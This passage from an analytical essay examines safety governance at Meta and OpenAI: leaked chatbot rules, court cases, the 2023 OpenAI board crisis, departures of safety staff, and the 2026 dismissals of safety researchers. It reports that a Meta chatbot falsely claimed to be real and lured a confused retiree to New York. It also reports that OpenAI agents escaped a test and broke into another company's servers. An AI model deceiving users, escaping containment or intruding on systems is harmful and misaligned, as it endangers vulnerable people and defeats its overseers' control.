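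Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and conceded that Meta had enforced the policies inconsistently. Meta did not revise the other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

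The standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet in person. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes what happened to Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had become confused after a stroke. "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta, flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train there, fell, and died three days later. The label "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, next to a blue check mark like those Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. The fall was an accident, but he would not have been going to the station without the invitation. Four months after he died, the same character invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan.

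### Who decided

Although a few bad examples could get past busy reviewers in a 200-page document, the line drawn at age 13 makes it hard to accept Stone's word "erroneous", which suggests a failure of review rather than a decision. Somebody had evidently thought about which children and which words the rule should cover.

Further evidence comes from internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against Meta and filed in January 2026. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), another Reuters story, describes them, but no court had made the finding its headline reports. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he could not defend letting adults create romantic companions that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a summary of a meeting that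 February, Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public story about choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the generative AI leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked in an email whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

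Stone accused the state of cherry-picking, with some justification, because the same messages record Zuckerberg's view that chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic companions. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited documents, so they give his staff's account of what he wanted. That account matches what two people told Horwitz, that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The evidence supports the conclusion that Meta's leaders heard the objections, accepted some of them, and rejected others because they wanted a more engaging product.

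### Inquiries, courts and teen protections

In September 2023, Senator Edward Markey urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, and he urged it again in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* after the Reuters story. Hawley opened an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots. Meta trained its bots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers and limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported that Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokeswoman, admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial and more than two years after Markey's first request, Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had a new version.

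Meta then lost in New Mexico, where a jury imposed a $375 million penalty for 75,000 violations of consumer law. In August, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million toward repairing the harm to young people, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), which also reports the jury's penalty. The same month, less than ten days into a separate trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. It will pay up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on rivals accepting similar obligations. It will also limit teenagers' hours on its apps and submit to an independent auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

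The cases behind these sums were about social media, so the sums were not for the chatbot rules. New Mexico's summary lists claims about deceptive statements on safety, recommendation algorithms, age checks and addictive design. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that AI chatbots, including Meta's own, are "completely out of scope" of the states' deal. Two months after the deal, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

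Meta (2026) describes the settlement as part of its long-standing work for parents and teenagers. It points to Teen Accounts, which have applied protections automatically since 2024. Automatic settings are an improvement on optional ones. The states had accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of advertising a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break even though very few of them used it.

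### Meta's safety framework and its 2026 models

Meta's treatment of dangerous capabilities looks much more orderly. It published a safety framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the stricter and broader Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduces the new framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning an AI that acts outside human direction. For each, Meta estimates how dangerous a model would be without safeguards and then how much risk remains with them.

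Meta released Muse Spark with a long report on these tests and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Meta separately tested a version in which several AI agents work on a problem together, since it might have been more dangerous, and found that it stayed within the same thresholds. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta disclosed that the next model, which was more capable, reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model.

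A careful company would also tell the public that a model was dangerous without safeguards and describe what it had done about it. But Meta's own teams wrote the report, and Meta decided that the safeguards were good enough. Every department responsible for raising objections had also cleared the chatbot rules. The main difference is that outsiders can read the Muse Spark reports and criticize the reasoning, whereas they learned of the chatbot rules only through a leak.

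### From consumer harm to dangerous capabilities

Galactica failed mostly because Meta's researchers overrated their model. The public corrected them within days, and Meta restricted access to its next model, so it seems to have learned something. Better testing could prevent a failure like that, but it could not have prevented the chatbot rules, because Meta's specialists had already described the problem and their superiors overruled them. The rules are the more worrying case for catastrophic risk, because a safety framework only works if the people in charge accept unwelcome results when doing so is against their interests.

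Whether Meta would behave the same way with a dangerous model depends on the kind of danger. Companion chatbots bring in users, and the harm they do is scattered and hard to trace. Helping someone make a pathogen brings in no revenue, and one attack traced to Meta's model could ruin the company. Refusing such requests also costs little. A company can therefore be careless about harm to teenagers but careful about pathogens, and the Muse Spark reports are consistent with that.

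Loss of control is different, because the safeguard might be to delay a model or not build it, and Meta would then lose its place in the race. The chatbot record is a fairer guide here, as is another Reuters investigation, part of the work that won its reporters a Pulitzer Prize. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* summarizes the finding that Meta expected a tenth of its 2024 revenue to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In both cases, Meta knew about a harm and tolerated much of it for the sake of growth or revenue. By its own tests, Meta has not yet had a model dangerous enough to force such a choice over loss of control.

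Meta's leaders have not shared the fears of catastrophe that the other companies have expressed publicly, and LeCun openly ridiculed such fears. Meta's choices are therefore weak evidence of how the other companies would behave.

The timing of Meta's corrections should worry even people who expect no catastrophe. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. Meta's written rules still permitted romantic talk with children until Reuters asked about them that August. Meta closed the companion chatbots to teenagers as a trial approached, and it accepted the states' terms during another trial. Each time, it acted after outsiders had exposed a harm that was already happening, which would be too late for the kind of failure pessimists fear.

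## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis in documents and testimony

OpenAI's founders had set up the company so that its board could overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman, whereas nobody at Meta could overrule Zuckerberg. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned to the job within five days. Pessimists cite the episode as a failed test of whether a board with a duty to safety can control a frontier company. For years the public had to judge it mostly from leaks and a law firm's summary, but five of the main participants have since testified under oath in a lawsuit.

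### A board with a duty to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a commercial company controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called the arrangement "capped-profit". The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Investors and employees all signed agreements that the company's charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize.

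By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, explained that a majority could add or remove directors and that the board answered only to itself. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

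Investors therefore could not dismiss the directors. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified in 2026 that the structure could resist investor pressure but worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit the same day.

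Executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that losing the company would go against its mission. Toner answered that losing it would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's structure allows for her answer, even if it sounds reckless, because a duty to humanity could in an extreme case require closing the company. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, later testified that he could imagine such a case but did not think this was one.

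By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, according to Fortune (2023).

On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They called the directors incapable of overseeing the company and threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the whole board resigned. Sutskever also signed the letter, and he wrote publicly that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

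On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. Altman added that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

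The public had little information that week. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to sell AI products and how to limit the harm to the public. Fortune (2023) repeated this account and added that people believed Sutskever was the ringleader. Later testimony supports the claim that Sutskever led the effort much better than the claim that the two men disagreed about commercial speed.

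### The law firm's review and Toner's account

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust in him, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

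WilmerHale had more evidence than any other inquiry, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, so finding that he had to go would have meant reversing their own first decision. Sutskever has since testified that he knows of no reason to doubt their independence. The summary did not clear Altman of the charge that he had not been candid with the board. WilmerHale found that the board's announcement accurately described its reasons, which means the directors believed the charge.

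Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had more than once given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She had lost her board seat and was not speaking under oath, but she could describe what Altman had told the board better than almost anyone.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Sutskever's questioning under oath on 1 October 2025. Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because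 he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had also written that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He didn't speak to several other people he named in the memo either, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though no new facts had changed his view. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

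Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both facts gave him reason to go easy on Altman, but he also now runs a rival company. His evidence is most persuasive where it reflects badly on him, as in his testimony about checking sources, and where he describes what he witnessed himself. He said, for example, that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

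Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. OpenAI's lawyer raised the talks in a way that made Toner seem partial to a competitor, and Sutskever agreed that an article she had published that October praising Anthropic was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. Yet OpenAI had been telling investors since 2019 that it might merge with a like-minded rival to avoid a race.

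Murati supplied the evidence against Altman, replaced him as CEO, and within two days tried to give him the job back. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she supported his return because she feared the company would fall apart. She could distrust Altman and still think that removing him this way would wreck the company.

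### Musk v. OpenAI

Murati and the others testified because Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk had an interest in damaging a competitor of his own company, xAI, and his lawyers chose which parts of the crisis to emphasize. But the witnesses faced penalties for lying, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them too.

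Toner testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause." Fortune (2026) reported that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, Toner was used to the board not being very informed and concluded that Altman did not want to help it oversee him. McCauley listed "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had brought to the board.

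Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled them, he replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. According to Quartz (2026), he also complained that the board gave him hardly any justification when it dismissed him, a complaint that WilmerHale's summary largely supports.

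After two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and on 18 May Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that the jury never ruled on the substance of the complaint, so the trial did not settle who was telling the truth. Musk said he would appeal.

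The four witnesses against Altman are not fully independent. Sutskever wrote the memo that helped persuade Toner and McCauley, and most of its evidence came from Murati. But each of the four also described things they had experienced directly, and those accounts agree that Altman told different people different things and that the board often did not know what it needed to know. They disagree with him mainly about whether he meant to deceive anyone. Accounts of Sutskever's preparations also differ slightly. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he had collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least that long but gathered the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

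### The dispute over a safety review

One allegation in Sutskever's memo bears directly on care. Under a heading about lying to Murati, the memo covers a disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo (a newer version of GPT-4) and the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). TokenFeed, an automated news digest, adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

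Sutskever cannot corroborate Murati's allegation. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed what Murati told him. The allegation therefore rests on her word, and Altman could have misunderstood what a lawyer told him. If she is right about his intent, Altman gave a false reason for skipping a safety review, and the review took place only because a colleague checked.

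The India test had reportedly bypassed the same safety board a year earlier. The safety board's review was also not very rigorous. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and she compared making AI models to alchemy because nobody has a clear way to test whether one is safe.

### OpenAI's governance since the crisis

In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors who had held senior posts at the Gates Foundation, Sony and Instacart. OpenAI also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. In September 2024 the board gave formal authority to a Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how the company develops and releases models.

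OpenAI then planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Investors had a strong interest in such a change, since they put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, The Fletcher School notes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected to the loss of oversight, and OpenAI changed the plan.

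Under the version that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as its owners' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 percent of it at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the powers that the Foundation kept:

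- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' money.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.

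This structure is weaker than the 2019 one in some respects. Investors' returns are no longer capped, and directors can weigh profit against the mission on matters other than safety and security. The Foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board could choose to give up. But the Foundation must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. The board answered to nobody in 2023, but two public officials can now hold it to specific promises.

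Critics doubted that the powers would mean much. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The directors had tried something similar in 2023, but they lost. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the power to replace the company's directors meant little while the two boards had almost the same members. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was then the only director who sat solely on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain, the campaign Hedley helped to organize, still judged the result a substantial improvement on the first plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won.

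In September 2026 the Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He has no vote on the company's board, so he and Kolter can judge a release without being responsible for the company's profits. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years at 15 percent, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company that wanted only a compliant committee would probably not have picked him. But he is one of eleven directors, nine of whom sit on both boards.

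### Three readings of the crisis

Many pessimists take the crisis to mean that OpenAI tried safety oversight and it failed. This reading implies that the directors acted out of concern for safety and that people with a stake in the business defeated them. The events of that weekend fit the second part well, since Microsoft's offer meant that staff could leave OpenAI and still have jobs under Altman. The evidence about the directors' motives is mixed. Murati's testimony about the safety review supports a safety motive, as does the report that the India test was one of the board's red flags. Sutskever also testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE. But WilmerHale, which had the documents, found that the board did not act because of concerns about product safety.

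The best-supported account of why the board acted is that the quarrel was about Altman's honesty and management. Sutskever's memo is full of complaints about how Altman treated people, with headings such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira’s Feedback". Toner's testimony and WilmerHale's summary also support this account. The quarrel could still have involved safety. Part-time directors know about a skipped review only if somebody tells them, so a chief executive they cannot believe is a safety problem even when he has done nothing dangerous. WilmerHale could therefore be right about the motive even though the India test counted as a red flag, since a director could mind the missing approval mainly because nobody had told her about it.

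The board prepared poorly. The directors relied on a memo that its author had not checked, gave Altman no hearing and did not foresee the staff revolt. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Altman's defenders can argue that the board was clumsy and that its failure reveals little about anyone's care. Better preparation might have won over more of the staff, especially if the board had published some of its evidence. But the board's mistakes cannot explain what Murati and the directors say happened before the dismissal, and Microsoft would have had billions of dollars at stake however well the board had behaved.

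Boards at ordinary companies also fall out with founders over candour and lose, so the crisis is only modest evidence that OpenAI was careless with its models. It is much stronger evidence that a board's legal power has limits. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they lost because the employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The safety committee could face the same pressure if it blocked a valuable model, since employees own shares whose price might depend on the release. Employees would accept a delay of a few months more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive, particularly if the committee explained its reasons, which the 2023 board never did.

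## Safety staff who left and teams that were closed

In August 2024, nine months after Altman returned to OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left. Pessimists cite departures like these because the people who left had seen the safety work from inside, and some said publicly that it was failing. But people also leave for better jobs, and two of the best-known former employees praised OpenAI when they left.

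### Superalignment and its promised computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. This was a large commitment because computing power is OpenAI's main expense, as Lawfare pointed out.

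Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people who said that the team never got the computing power it was promised. OpenAI had not set a clear way to count the 20 percent. If it meant to spread the amount evenly over four years, most of it was not yet due when OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. That reading favors OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why the team was so short of computing power that its leader complained publicly.

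Leike and Sutskever both left that month. Leike wrote on X that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power for crucial research. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

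Sutskever gave no such reasons. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him. A month later he founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, both men left over safety concerns, but only Leike said so at the time. But Sutskever's farewell is poor evidence of what he thought, because six months earlier he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and tried to remove him.

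OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into the rest of its research. Lawfare wrote that the best explanation was that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The facts don't establish this, because OpenAI had just lost both of the team's leaders and had to reorganize. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety teams, and all the companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the company. Critics answered that a dedicated team is better at getting resources and a say in decisions.

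Kokotajlo said that some of Superalignment's members moved to other OpenAI teams and were allowed to do similar work there. Two years later, OpenAI still employed people to test whether its models were misaligned and to find ways of monitoring them. But the reorganization removed a team that had been publicly promised a fixed share of the company's computing power, along with leaders who could complain when the company didn't provide it.

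### The exit agreements

In May 2024, days after Leike and Sutskever left, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, meaning equity they had received as part of their pay and owned outright after working there long enough.

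Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but it makes him responsible. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and had released nearly all of them from the promise.

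Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he quit in April 2024. He expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth, but he kept it. His criticism is more credible because he was willing to give up that money to be free to make it. The agreements also make it harder to interpret the silence of employees who left earlier, since they may have had no complaint or may have had a large sum of money at stake.

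In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism of the company over risk, and to let staff take concerns about risk to regulators and the public. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

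OpenAI's exit agreements are some of the clearest evidence here because they were in writing and the company admitted they were wrong. Other companies also pay departing employees to stay quiet, but threatening to take away equity an employee already owns is unusually harsh. A company that expects its product to be dangerous especially needs to hear from people who think it is making mistakes.

### AGI Readiness and later reorganizations

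OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left the company. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described the team's job as thinking about policies to help the company and society at large. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. But he said he was leaving mainly because he wanted to publish freely and be more independent of the industry.

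Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had resigned. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, as Fortune (2025) reported, and argued that even a company that wants to be responsible has to keep up with rivals that cut corners. Adler's complaint, like Brundage's, is about the situation all the companies are in, so it fits Yudkowsky's account of a bad equilibrium better than the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless.

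In February 2026 OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". In July Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, left as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

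This merger has much the same advantages and drawbacks as Meta's decision to move its Responsible AI staff into product teams. Safety staff who want a delay must now ask an executive who is also responsible for research progress. Glaese might handle that conflict well, but without a separate safety head who reports to top management, the outcome depends more on one person's character.

### Resignations in early 2026

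Some of the resignations that newspapers grouped together as safety warnings had little to do with catastrophic risk. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his remark that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but notes that he did not say why he was leaving. According to Tech Brew (2026), Sharma was worried about more than AI and planned to study poetry. His letter deserves some weight because of his job, but it contains no verifiable claims about Anthropic.

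Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI to Facebook and feared that its promises about the advertisements would not last. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left after the company made a deal with the Pentagon, although she expressed deep respect for Altman and his team, as Gizmodo reported. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". These are serious objections to how OpenAI makes money and whom it works for. They are relevant to whether it keeps its word under commercial pressure, but they are very limited evidence of how it tests dangerous models.

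### Jacob Coxon's warning

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after four months there, to warn the public about AI. He gave up his equity to do so, Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). In a post on X, Coxon warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" within this decade. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

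Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believed, which he could have learned from a few weeks of conversation, although four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions. Two people who still worked at Anthropic also confirmed the claim. Evan Hubinger wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

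Their agreement shows that some people building AI think the danger is real, but not that they are right or that Anthropic handles the danger badly. Pessimists take it as a sign of civilizational inadequacy, because the builders know the stakes and continue anyway. Anthropic usually defends itself by saying that less careful companies would build the technology if it stopped. Neither Hubinger nor Marks had resigned.

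### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

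OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details of what any of them had done. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

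The three researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their accounts of the three cases are quite different:

- Korbak says that OpenAI gave him a reason only orally, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it, and he says he followed them as they stood.
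- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Many models reason in written text before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but some new designs would make it less informative. Balesni says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers and coordinated with executives and board members.
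- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She says that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking a story about a less monitorable design to The Information, a technology news site, and say they don't know who did. In rumours inside OpenAI, they were also accused over a shared board-level memo, but according to the letter nobody had ever raised the accusation with them.

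Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Wang's version would be easy to check, because there should be records of her request to the IT department and her message to the executive. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to say little about former employees, and explaining what they did with the sensitive information might require revealing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that Achiam, who had left the company in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but thought OpenAI had to say what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

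Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Nothing public proves that motive. The letter's claim is more modest and easier to accept, that staff no longer know what is allowed and have become afraid to speak. That could be true even if all three broke a rule. Employees who see a colleague escorted out after talking to an auditor, and hear no explanation, will probably tell the next auditor less.

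Altman had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to limit METR's access, and in their letter they asked it to keep the promise. They were also proud of the investigation and credited OpenAI with a culture that had, until that week, encouraged them to disagree openly. People who are angry at a former employer don't often include such praise, which makes the rest of the letter more believable.

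### David Robinson's essay

Days after the dismissals, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Few people outside top management had probably seen more of how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release.

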